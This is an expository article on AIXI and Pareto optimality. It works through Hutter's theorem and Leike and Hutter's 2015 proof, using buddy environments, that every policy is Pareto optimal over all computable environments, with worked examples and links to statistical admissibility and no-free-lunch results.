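# Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy, not only AIXI, is Pareto optimal

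## AIXI and Hutter's claim that it is Pareto optimal

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every other agent is also Pareto optimal when the environments considered are all the computable ones. This includes an agent that does nothing and an agent that seeks out low reward.

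Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It combines two older theories, Ray Solomonoff's account of how to predict data from an unknown source and sequential decision theory, which tells an agent how to act when it knows the probabilities. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition sums over all programs. People have run simplified approximations, and Hutter's course slides on *Universal Artificial Intelligence* include tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified poker among the test games. AIXI itself serves as a standard for comparing other agents, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still presents it that way. Nobody can test such a standard by experiment, so the case for calling it ideal relies heavily on theorems. One is Hutter's 2002 proof, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*,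 that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

### Actions, percepts and value

In each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, also from a finite set. A percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy, usually written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and a history is consistent with $\pi$ if $\pi$ could have produced its actions. Policies here are deterministic unless stated otherwise. This doesn't limit how much reward an agent can achieve, since some deterministic policy always does as well as the best randomised one.

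An environment, written $\nu$ or $\mu$, is a rule that specifies the probability of the next percept given the history and the latest action. That probability may depend on anything that has happened since the first step. The environment need not have a visible state or allow the agent to recover from a mistake. The only structural restriction is that percepts cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take.

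Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, illustrates the set-up with a coin game. At each step the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time and "zero" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess "one". If the coins are heavily biased, a different constant guess may be best, and an agent that does not know the bias has to learn it by playing.

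The phrase "all computable environments" is slightly loose. Leike and Hutter's class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The estimates keep getting better, but there may be no way to tell how close the latest one is. Leike and Hutter also let the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to less than 1. The missing part can be read as the chance that the environment stops, though they call the device a technical trick and their results don't depend on this reading. The class includes every environment that an ordinary program can simulate, as well as some whose probabilities can only be approximated from below. It is still countable, because there are only countably many programs.

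It remains to say what counts as doing well over a long run of rewards. Legg compares an agent that collects 0.5 in every step with one that averages 0.1 for 90 steps while it looks for something better, and then collects 1 in every step. After 100 steps the totals are 50 and 19. After 1,000 steps they are 500 and 919. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, and the theory leaves that open. It takes as given a discount weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ for each step, and requires only that the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_k$ for the sum of the weights from step $k$ on:

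$$\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \gamma_{k+2} + \dots$$

The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then its expected discounted reward, divided by the total weight:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \gamma_3 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The expectation is over the histories that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce together. Dividing by $\Gamma_1$ keeps the value between 0, for an agent that never receives reward, and 1, for an agent that always receives the maximum.

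A common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \alpha^t$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With these weights, Legg's slow starter has the higher value once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.991. Setting the weights to 1 up to step $m$ and to 0 afterwards gives a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, and the value is then the average reward per step. The ratio $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$ is the share of the total weight that remains when step $k$ begins. Two policies that act alike for the first $k$ steps can therefore differ in value by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$ in any environment.

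### The mixture, and AIXI as its best policy

If the agent knew the true environment $\mu$, the best policy would be whichever one maximises $V_\mu^\pi$. It does not know $\mu$. The Bayesian way round this is to fix a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that might be the true one, and to give each environment $\nu$ in the class a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to 1 (Leike and Hutter also allow less than 1). These weights are the prior. The average of all environments in the class, weighted by the prior, is the mixture:

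$$\xi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu$$

Like any single environment, the mixture $\xi$ assigns a probability to the next percept given a history and an action, so policies have values in it. A policy with the highest value in $\xi$ is called $\xi$-optimal, or Bayes-optimal for that prior. It needs no separate learning procedure, because as the history grows, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that gave the observed percepts a high probability, and the policy's actions change accordingly.

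AIXI is a $\xi$-optimal policy when $\mathcal{M}$ contains all computable environments. The usual weight for an environment $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, a numerical version of Occam's razor, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on some universal Turing machine (a computer that can run any program). An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of its weight. But program lengths depend on the machine. One with a built-in shorthand for some bizarre environment gives that environment a very short program and hence a large weight, so choosing the universal Turing machine amounts to choosing the prior. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) called this dependence slight, a judgement that Leike and Hutter's paper also challenges.

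Two policies can tie for the highest value in the mixture $\xi$, and then both count as AIXI for that machine. Leike and Hutter therefore define AIXI as any policy that is optimal in $\xi$ after every history. At least one such policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

### Pareto optimality in a one-step example

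A policy that suits the true environment better than AIXI does will beat AIXI there, and will probably do worse in some other environment. Even a simple example shows that nobody can reasonably ask for a policy that is best in every environment. Suppose the agent acts only once, choosing from three actions, and the class contains two environments, $E_1$ and $E_2$, with prior weights 0.6 and 0.4.

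| Action | Reward in $E_1$ | Reward in $E_2$ | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is best in $E_1$ and B is best in $E_2$, so the choice between them depends on which environment one expects. The objection to C does not depend on this, because switching from C to A gains a full unit of reward in $E_1$ and loses no reward in $E_2$.

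Pareto dominance makes the complaint precise. One policy dominates another, relative to a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, if its value is at least as high in every environment in the class and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ if no policy dominates it. In the example, A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is worse in one environment, and C dominates neither of them. So A and B are Pareto optimal and C is not.

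The definition depends on the class $\mathcal{M}$ but not on the prior. If $\mathcal{M}$ contained only $E_1$, A would dominate B as well. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 affect only the last column of the table, where A scores highest and is therefore the Bayes-optimal action.

### Hutter's theorem and its proof

The theorem is that a $\xi$-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal{M}$. Hutter gave two versions, Theorem 2 for an agent with a finite lifetime and Theorem 6 for discounted reward. The theorem also appears in chapter 5 of Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), and Leike and Hutter cite it as Theorem 5.32. The proof is short enough that the course slides set it as an exercise.

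It starts from the fact that value is linear in the environment. Fix a policy. Its value in $\xi$ is a sum over possible histories, and each history contributes its discounted reward times its probability under $\xi$. That probability is by definition the weighted average of the probabilities under the individual environments. Since every term is non-negative, one can add up the terms environment by environment, and the result is

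$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, V_\nu^\pi$$

The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the members of the class. In the last column of the table above, for example, A gets $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 0 = 0.6$.

Now let $\pi^*$ be a $\xi$-optimal policy, and suppose for contradiction that some policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates it. Then $V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \ge V_\nu^{\pi^*}$ for every $\nu$ in the class, with strict inequality for at least one. Multiply each of these inequalities by the weight $w_\nu$ and add them up. All the weights are positive, so the strict inequality survives:

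$$V_\xi^{\tilde\pi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \;>\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi^*} = V_\xi^{\pi^*}$$

So $\tilde\pi$ has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi^*$. But $\pi^*$ has the highest value in the mixture of any policy, so no such $\tilde\pi$ exists and $\pi^*$ is Pareto optimal.

Apart from linearity, which holds for every policy, the argument uses only the facts that the weights are positive and that $\pi^*$ maximises the weighted average. It does not depend on computability, on simple environments weighing more than complicated ones, or on the agent learning anything. It works equally well for a class of two environments, and for a prior that puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on something absurd. Hutter presented this generality as a strength, stressing that the result imposes no conditions on $\mathcal{M}$. It also means that what the theorem establishes about AIXI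 holds equally for any Bayes-optimal policy with any positive prior.

Both facts are necessary. The weights must be positive because a Bayes-optimal action could otherwise be dominated. Suppose the example had a fourth action D that yields 1 in $E_1$ and 0.5 in $E_2$, and the prior gave $E_2$ weight zero. A and D would tie at a mixture value of 1, so A would be one of the Bayes-optimal actions even though D dominates it. With the original weights, D scores 0.8 and A scores 0.6, so A is not Bayes-optimal.

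Hutter's argument also requires exact maximisation. If a policy only comes within some small $\varepsilon$ of the highest mixture value, the argument no longer excludes a policy that dominates it. The same sum only limits the dominating policy's advantage in any environment $\nu$ to at most $\varepsilon / w_\nu$, which is no limit at all when $w_\nu$ is tiny. This is relevant because AIXI is incomputable, and a program that somebody could run would at best come close to the maximum.

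Hutter's Theorem 6 extends the result beyond the first step. It states that after any history, no policy dominates the $\xi$-optimal one in future discounted reward. The proof is the same, except that each prior weight $w_\nu$ is replaced by a posterior weight, which is $w_\nu$ times the probability of the history's percepts under $\nu$, divided by their probability under $\xi$. The posterior weight is positive for every environment except those that gave the observed percepts probability zero. The argument does not cover those environments, for the reason that action D illustrates. Leike and Hutter avoid this issue because they compare values at the start, when the history is empty and has ruled out no environment.

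### How much Hutter claimed for the result

Hutter's 2002 paper calls Pareto optimality "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", and Hutter repeated the remark a year later. A policy with a dominating rival is not optimal, because one could switch to the rival without doing worse in any environment. The condition may therefore rule out some policies, but it does not show that the remaining ones are good, and Hutter did not claim that it does.

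A Pareto optimal policy can still allow a change that raises value a lot in many environments and lowers it a little in a few, and such a change might be worth making. Hutter's 2002 paper therefore also proves that AIXI is "balanced" Pareto optimal, meaning that it has the highest prior-weighted average value over the class. In the example, switching from A to B gains 0.4 in weighted value and loses 0.6.

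Hutter's main claim in the 2003 survey is much larger than Pareto optimality. He expects AIXI to be "universally optimal", roughly in the sense that no other program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. He presents this as an expectation that needs support, and lists Pareto optimality among several concepts that might help make it precise, warning that some of them are weaker than one would like. Criticism of the Pareto theorem should distinguish it from the larger claim, because Hutter proved the theorem correctly but never offered it as a proof of universal optimality.

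In the abstract of the thesis, Legg describes the Pareto optimality theorem and a result about convergence to optimal behaviour as "the strongest known results for a completely general purpose agent". Legg is more guarded in the body of the thesis, noting that the Pareto results leave open the possibility that all general agents, including AIXI, typically perform poorly, and that there may be many Pareto optimal agents for any class of environments.

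Action B is a small instance of this. The theorem leads from Bayes-optimal to Pareto optimal, and for a given prior there is no way back: B is Pareto optimal, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 its mixture value is 0.4 and A's is 0.6. One might reply that B is at least Bayes-optimal for some other prior, for instance with the two weights swapped. Even that is not true of Pareto optimal actions in general. Take a cautious action that pays 0.4 in both environments, and compare it with A and B. Neither dominates it, since each pays nothing in one of the two environments. Yet its mixture value is 0.4 whatever the weights are, while the better of A and B always gets at least 0.5. (The example depends on the restriction to deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin between A and B expects 0.5 in each environment, which dominates the cautious action.)

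So a policy can be Pareto optimal without being the best choice under the given prior, or under any prior. The more policies fail the Pareto test, the more demanding it is. In the table, one action out of three fails. Hutter's proof does not establish how many policies fail when the class contains all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter show that none do.

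## The proof that every policy is Pareto optimal

In the one-step example, action C is not Pareto optimal because neither environment rewards it. Suppose the class had a third environment, $E_3$, in which C earns 1 and A and B earn 0. Then neither A nor B would dominate C, since both earn less than C in $E_3$. C would now be Pareto optimal, even though it would do no better than before in $E_1$ and $E_2$. The class of all computable environments is so large that, for any policy and any other policy that might dominate it, the class already contains an environment like $E_3$. Leike and Hutter prove their theorem by constructing that environment.

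### What the theorem states

Theorem 18 of the 2015 paper is that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class $\mathcal{M}$ that contains all the computable environments. The paper's technical name for these environments is lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, "chronological" means that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its later actions, and "semimeasure" means that the probabilities may add up to less than 1.

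"Every policy" includes policies that no program can carry out, such as AIXI, so Hutter's theorem becomes a special case for this class, but the two proofs have little in common. Hutter's proof works for any class of environments, but only for a policy that maximises a weighted average with positive weights. Leike and Hutter's proof puts no condition on the policy and depends entirely on what the class contains. It also assumes that two of the possible percepts have the same observation, which the paper writes as 0, and rewards of 0 and 1.

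### The argument

Suppose some policy $\pi$ is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates it. Let $\rho$ be an environment in $\mathcal{M}$ in which $\tilde\pi$ has a higher value than $\pi$.

The two policies have different values in $\rho$, so they must choose different actions after some history consistent with $\pi$. Let $h'$ be a shortest such history, with $k-1$ steps. The policies agree at every step of $h'$, so $h'$ is also consistent with $\tilde\pi$, and they first differ at step $k$.

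Reward must still count at step $k$, which means that $\Gamma_k > 0$. If $\Gamma_k$ were zero, no weight would remain once the policies part, so they would have equal values everywhere, including in $\rho$, where the rival is supposed to do better. (Leike and Hutter choose $h'$ slightly differently. They also require the rival to have the higher value in $\rho$ from $h'$ onwards, which gives $\Gamma_k > 0$ directly.)

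Now define the buddy environment $\mu$. For the first $k-1$ steps it returns the percepts $e'_1, \dots, e'_{k-1}$ of the history $h'$, whatever the agent does. After that, everything depends on the agent's action at step $k$. If it is the action that $\pi$ would take, $\mu$ pays reward 1 in every step from then on, and if it is any other action, $\mu$ pays 0 in every step from then on. With percepts written as pairs of observation and reward, the percept at step $t$ is

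$$e_t = \begin{cases} e'_t & \text{if } t < k, \\ (0,1) & \text{if } t \ge k \text{ and } a_k = \pi(h'), \\ (0,0) & \text{if } t \ge k \text{ and } a_k \ne \pi(h'). \end{cases}$$

Put both policies into $\mu$. They receive the percepts of $h'$ and respond with the actions of $h'$, so they collect the same rewards $r'_1, \dots, r'_{k-1}$. At step $k$, $\pi$ takes the action that pays and $\tilde\pi$ takes a different one. Their values are

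$$V_\mu^{\pi} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \gamma_t r'_t + \Gamma_k\right), \qquad V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \gamma_t r'_t,$$

and $\pi$ is ahead by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, which is positive. A program can easily compute $\mu$, so $\mu$ is in the class, and the rival has a lower value there than $\pi$. That contradicts the assumption that the rival dominates $\pi$. (The paper gives the difference as $\Gamma_k$, leaving out the factor $1/\Gamma_1$. This is harmless, because only the sign matters.)

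The buddy environment $\mu$ depends on the rival only through the history $h'$ after which the rival first departs from $\pi$, so all rivals that first depart after $h'$ do badly in the same $\mu$. Rivals that first depart after a different history require a different environment, which is why Leike and Hutter speak of a set of buddy environments that together prevent any rival from Pareto dominating $\pi$.

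### An example with a policy that does nothing

Let the discount weights be $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, so the first three steps count for 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. All the weights together add up to $\Gamma_1 = 1$, and the weights from step 3 on add up to $\Gamma_3 = 1/4$. Let $\pi$ be the policy that does nothing, ever. Suppose that AIXI also does nothing in the first two steps, receives two percepts with reward 0, and then presses a button at step 3. (What AIXI would really do depends on the universal Turing machine. Any departure at step 3 gives the same numbers.)

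The history $h'$ then consists of two steps in which the agent does nothing and receives nothing. The buddy environment $\mu$ repeats those two percepts, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at step 3. Exchanging the roles in this construction gives AIXI a buddy that instead rewards pressing the button at step 3.

| Environment | Reward in steps 1 and 2 | Reward from step 3 on, after doing nothing at step 3 | Reward from step 3 on, after pressing at step 3 | Value of doing nothing | Value of AIXI |
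|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Mirror of $\mu$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The first row shows that AIXI does not dominate the idle policy, and the second shows that the idle policy does not dominate AIXI. The two environments give identical percepts until the agent chooses at step 3, so no agent can find out in time which one it is in. AIXI can only go by its prior, which may well give the mirror environment more weight than $\mu$. Pressing is then a sensible bet, but dominance does not depend on the prior.

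If the two percepts in $h'$ had carried some reward, both policies would have collected it, and the gap would still be 1/4. If AIXI pressed the button at the first step, $h'$ would be empty and the values in $\mu$ would be 1 and 0. If it waited until step 21, the gap would shrink to $2^{-20}$, less than a millionth. That would still prevent dominance, since the definition sets no minimum margin.

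### Places where the proof may look suspicious

The buddy environment is computable even when it is tailored to an incomputable policy such as AIXI. An environment that compared every action with AIXI's would be incomputable, but the buddy environment compares only one. Its program stores a finite list of $k-1$ percepts and one action. If the agent has two possible actions, there are two candidate programs, one rewarding each action, and one of them computes $\mu$. There may be no general method for finding out which action an incomputable policy takes after $h'$, and therefore which program is correct, but the proof requires only that $\mu$ belong to the class.

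This is also why the proof uses many buddy environments. For a computable $\pi$, one environment could be enough for all rivals. It would return random percepts as long as the agent acted as $\pi$ would, and reward 0 forever after the first departure. Any rival that departed while reward still counted would expect less reward than $\pi$. But a program for this environment has to compute $\pi$'s action at every step, so it exists only if $\pi$ is computable.

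The proof must also handle policies that differ only after histories neither of them produces. For example, "always do nothing" and "do nothing, but if you have ever pressed the button, keep pressing it" give different actions only after the button has been pressed, and neither policy ever presses it. They therefore earn the same rewards in every environment. No buddy environment favours one over the other, but the proof doesn't need one, because dominance requires a strictly higher value in some environment. The same is true of two policies that differ only after the end of a finite lifetime.

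The theorem also covers classes larger than that of the computable environments. This needs an argument, because adding environments to a class can destroy Pareto optimality. In the one-step example, action A earns 1 in $E_1$ and 0 in $E_2$, while D earns 1 and 0.5. If the class contains only $E_1$, neither action dominates the other, but once $E_2$ is added, D dominates A. This cannot happen to a class that already contains every computable environment. Suppose we add an environment, perhaps an uncomputable one, in which a rival policy has a higher value than $\pi$. The two policies must then take different actions after some history that both can reach, at a step that counts toward the value. The class already contains the buddy environment for that history, so the rival does not dominate $\pi$.

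The result does not depend on paradise and damnation, so a class without them would not be safe. Permanent reward and punishment make the sums short, but a single reward is enough. If $\mu$ in the example instead gives reward 1 at step 3 when the agent does nothing at that step, and 0 in all later steps whatever the agent does, the idle policy has value 1/8 and AIXI has value 0. If $\mu$ gives every policy reward 1 at each step from step 4 on, the values are 1/4 and 1/8. In general, $\Gamma_k > 0$ guarantees that some step $i \ge k$ has positive weight. Giving the single reward at step $i$, and making all other rewards independent of the agent's actions, puts $\pi$ ahead by $\gamma_i/\Gamma_1$. A positive reward smaller than 1 also works, and reduces the gap in proportion.

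### Policies that randomise

The 2015 proof compares deterministic policies with deterministic rivals. Allowing randomised rivals makes it harder to be Pareto optimal, as the cautious action in the one-step example illustrates, so extending the result to randomised policies needs its own proof. In Theorem 5.3 of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Leike (2016) proves that every policy, deterministic or randomised, is Pareto optimal even if the rivals may randomise.

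The buddy environment needs a small change for randomised policies, because two such policies can differ just by giving the same actions different probabilities. If their action probabilities after $h'$ differ, some action $\alpha$ is more likely under $\pi$ than under the other policy, since each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The new $\mu$ rewards $\alpha$.

The choice of $h'$ also requires some care. It should be a shortest history, among those that $\pi$ can reach, after which the two policies' action probabilities differ. Both policies then choose the earlier actions in $h'$ with the same probabilities, so in $\mu$ they reach $h'$ equally often. Call the probability of reaching it $p$. The difference in value is

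$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = p\,\bigl(\pi(\alpha \mid h') - \tilde\pi(\alpha \mid h')\bigr)\,\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1},$$

where $\pi(\alpha \mid h')$ is the probability that $\pi$ takes action $\alpha$ after $h'$. All the factors are positive. With the weights $2^{-t}$, suppose that both policies reach a two-step history $h'$ half the time, and that $\pi$ then does nothing with probability 0.7 and the rival with probability 0.6. The gap is $0.5 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.25 = 0.0125$.

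For this equation to hold, $\mu$ must also depend on the agent's earlier actions. In Leike's formula, as in the 2015 paper, the reward depends only on the action at step $k$. That was enough for deterministic policies, which both follow $h'$ with certainty, but it can fail for randomised ones. Suppose both policies toss a fair coin in step 1 to go left or right, and that in step 2 $\pi$ repeats its first action while the rival switches. An environment that rewards going left in step 2, whatever happened in step 1, rewards each of them half the time, so they tie. The fix is to give reward 0 forever once the agent departs from the actions of $h'$. If $h'$ begins with a step to the left, only an agent that goes left twice is rewarded. Policy $\pi$ does this half the time and the rival never does, so $\pi$ is ahead by $\frac{1}{2}\Gamma_2/\Gamma_1$, or 1/4 with the weights $2^{-t}$.

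Theorem 5.3 also requires less of the class $\mathcal{M}$, which only has to contain the computable measures. These are the environments whose probabilities always add up to 1 and whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. The buddy environment is one of them, because at every step it returns one particular percept with probability 1. The result therefore does not depend on the other members of the 2015 class, such as environments that may stop or whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

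### How small the class can be

Leike and Hutter add after their proof that $\mu$ is "just a finite-state POMDP", so Pareto optimality is trivial for smaller classes of environments too. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment with an internal state that the agent does not see directly. The agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the new state determines the probabilities of the percept. POMDPs are a standard model for problems in which an agent has incomplete information, and they are a far more familiar class than all computable environments.

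In the example with the idle policy, $\mu$ needs five states: a starting state, one for each of the two percepts in $h'$, one that gives reward 1 forever and one that gives reward 0 forever. In general it needs $k+2$ states. If the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, a difference between the policies matters only if it occurs by step $m$, so a class that contains every POMDP with at most $m+2$ states is large enough. With an infinite lifetime there is no such limit on the number of states, because another policy may first differ arbitrarily late.

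The class can even consist only of POMDPs in which no mistake is final. In the five-state example, suppose the last two states give their reward of 1 or 0 only once and then return the agent to the starting state, where it receives reward 0 for one step before the cycle begins again. The agent gets a new chance every four steps and can reach any state from any other by choosing suitable actions, a property Leike calls "weakly communicating". The idle policy is ahead by 1/8 after step 3. From step 5 on, the weights add up to only 1/16, so AIXI can't make up the difference even if it collects every later reward and the idle policy collects none. If later rewards counted for more, a longer wait before each new cycle would still keep AIXI from catching up.

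The argument fails in classes where early rewards constrain later ones tightly enough. Consider the class of all two-armed slot machines in which each arm pays a fixed amount every time the agent pulls it. One policy pulls the first arm and, if it receives the maximum reward of 1, switches permanently to the second arm. A rival policy acts the same way except that it stays with the first arm after a reward of 1. The rival never does worse, and it does better whenever the first arm pays 1, the second pays less, and reward still counts after step 1. It therefore dominates the switching policy. A buddy environment for the switching policy would have to pay 1 for the first pull of the first arm and less for later pulls of the same arm, which no machine in this class does.

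## Why the property cannot tell good agents from bad ones

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, so if every policy is Pareto optimal, no policy dominates any other. Any two policies therefore either have the same value in every computable environment, or each has a higher value than the other in at least one. So dominance, which was supposed to rank some policies above others, ranks no policy above another in this class of environments.

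AIXI is Pareto optimal, as Hutter proved, and so is the policy that always does nothing. A policy that picks every action at random is Pareto optimal too, by Leike's extension of the theorem to randomised policies. So is the policy that minimises expected reward in the mixture $\xi$, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". They point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns a minimiser into a maximiser. The twin sister therefore plans as well as AIXI does, but towards low reward. AIXI still doesn't dominate it, because some environment rewards exactly the action that the twin sister expects to be worst.

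Improving a policy never produces one that Pareto dominates the original. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug that makes a chess-playing agent resign on the first move of every game. The repaired policy does not dominate the broken one, because some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever only to agents that resign on the first move.

Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal still holds, but it is no longer evidence that AIXI is a good agent. A property can be evidence of that only if a bad agent might lack it, and every policy is Pareto optimal.

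### One improbable environment is enough

The size of the class causes this. In the one-step example with the third environment $E_3$, which rewards only action C, let the prior weights be 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01.

| Action | Reward in $E_1$ | Reward in $E_2$ | Reward in $E_3$ | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Action A is worth sixty times as much as C in the mixture, yet all three actions are Pareto optimal, because each is the only one that earns any reward in some environment. This would still be true if the weight of $E_3$ were cut to one in a billion, if C's reward there were cut to 0.001, or if we added a thousand environments in which A earns 1 and C earns nothing. A does not dominate C if C earns more than A in even one environment, no matter how improbable that environment is.

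Ignoring improbable environments can restore A's dominance over C. For example, a cut-off at a weight of 0.05 excludes $E_3$. But whether A dominates C then depends on the prior, which for AIXI means the choice of universal Turing machine, and dominance was appealing because it did not need a prior.

Ignoring small differences in value doesn't help. Suppose two deterministic policies first act differently at step $k$, after a history that both can produce. Each policy's buddy environment gives it a lead of $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, which is also the largest difference in value that any environment allows. So each policy's largest possible gain over the other equals its largest possible loss. In the earlier example, AIXI and the idle policy first act differently at step 3, and both the largest gain and the largest loss are 1/4. Any tolerance large enough to ignore AIXI's largest loss to the idle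 policy would also ignore its largest gain.

### Where the criterion still excludes something

In a narrow enough class of environments, some policies can be ruled out whatever the truth is. In Legg's game, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins land heads. If both coins land heads with the same unknown probability $p$, which is at least 1/2, the guess "two" is right with probability $p^2$ and the guess "zero" with probability $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.6$ these are 0.36 and 0.16, and at $p = 0.5$ they are equal. So "always guess two" dominates "always guess zero", and an agent can discard the second policy without judging how likely each value of $p$ is. Hutter's theorem therefore guarantees that, in this class, "always guess zero" is not Bayes-optimal for any positive prior.

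If the class also includes an environment with $p = 0.2$, no policy dominates always guessing "zero" any longer. In that environment, "zero" is right 64 per cent of the time, "one" 32 per cent and "two" 4 per cent, so always guessing "zero" is the best possible policy.

The assumption about the coins was therefore what excluded "always guess zero". AIXI is meant to work with hardly any assumptions, but Hutter warned in 2002 that a class containing every environment "leads at best to negative results". He proposed computability as a more useful restriction, but it turned out to be too weak, at least for dominance.

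### The defence that Hutter claimed only a necessary condition

Hutter called Pareto optimality only a necessary condition, and any optimal agent is undominated, so a defender can fairly say that the 2015 theorem does not contradict his original claim.

Hutter's theorem shows that no other policy dominates AIXI, but in this class of environments no policy dominates any other. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal, and the property cannot separate good agents from bad ones. A university would have the same problem if it selected students by requiring them to be under four metres tall, since every applicant would qualify.

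A better but more limited defence of Pareto optimality is that it does exclude some policies in a narrow class, such as that of the two coins. The 2015 result shows that it excludes none in AIXI's class, or in any other class rich enough to contain the buddy environments. For classes that contain all computable environments, Leike and Hutter conclude that Pareto optimality "is not a useful criterion for optimality".

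### Admissible rules in statistics

Statisticians have long used the same notion under the name admissibility. Abraham Wald, who introduced statistical decision theory, compared procedures by their risk, meaning the expected loss at each possible value of an unknown parameter. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. Admissibility becomes Pareto optimality when environments replace parameter values and lost reward replaces risk. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, describe admissibility as an "admittedly weak" criterion.

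Even in statistics, a silly rule can be admissible. A rule that ignores the data and always estimates the mean of a normal distribution as 17 makes no error if the mean is 17, and no different rule can match that. But other rules are inadmissible, and it can be hard to tell whether a given rule is one of them. For example, the Graybill–Deal estimator combines several normal samples that share an unknown mean, and Duanmu and colleagues' proof that it is admissible compares it only with certain unbiased procedures. The question is worth asking because of the narrow assumptions that the data are normal and the mean is shared.

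Wald also linked admissible procedures to Bayes procedures, each of which has the lowest average risk under some prior. His complete class theorems establish that, under strong compactness and continuity assumptions, the Bayes procedures form a complete set, meaning that every procedure outside the set is dominated by one inside it. Every admissible procedure is then Bayes. Without those assumptions this can fail, and *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) reports that the Bayes procedures generally do not form a complete set in noncompact problems.

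Duanmu and colleagues restore the link between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They prove that a procedure is admissible exactly when it is Bayes optimal for a prior that gives every parameter value a positive, perhaps infinitesimal, weight. Their theorem requires randomising between procedures to be allowed. Otherwise the cautious action in the one-step example would be a counterexample, because it is undominated but not best under any prior.

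Complete class theorems are valuable mainly as an argument for being Bayesian. In a problem where the Bayes procedures are complete, anyone using a non-Bayesian procedure could switch to a Bayesian one that dominates it, meaning one that is never worse and sometimes better. The argument works only if some procedures are dominated, and no policy is dominated across the class of all computable environments. The only complete set is therefore the set of all policies, because a policy can be left out only if another dominates it.

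If one treats the choice of a policy as a single decision, the theorem with infinitesimal weights implies that every policy is Bayes for some prior. Leike and Hutter reach similar conclusions with ordinary positive weights. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they show that any policy is the only optimal one under some prior over all computable environments. For an infinite lifetime, they show that for any computable policy, including the idle one, a prior can be chosen that brings AIXI's value as close as desired to that policy's value in every environment. Calling an agent Bayesian therefore rules out hardly any behaviour unless the prior is specified.

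Wald's worst-case criterion also fails to distinguish good agents from bad ones. AIXI's class of environments includes one that gives reward 0 forever, so the worst-case value of every policy is 0.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The 2015 result also resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began to publish in the 1990s. They concern algorithms that learn from examples or search for the best value of an unknown function. If all possible problems are equally likely, all such algorithms perform equally well on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) examines a version in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

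Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives an example similar to AIXI's twin sister. The task is to find low values of a function. One algorithm moves downhill, and the other moves uphill, away from the goal. Over all functions, each algorithm beats the other equally often if each win is weighted by its size.

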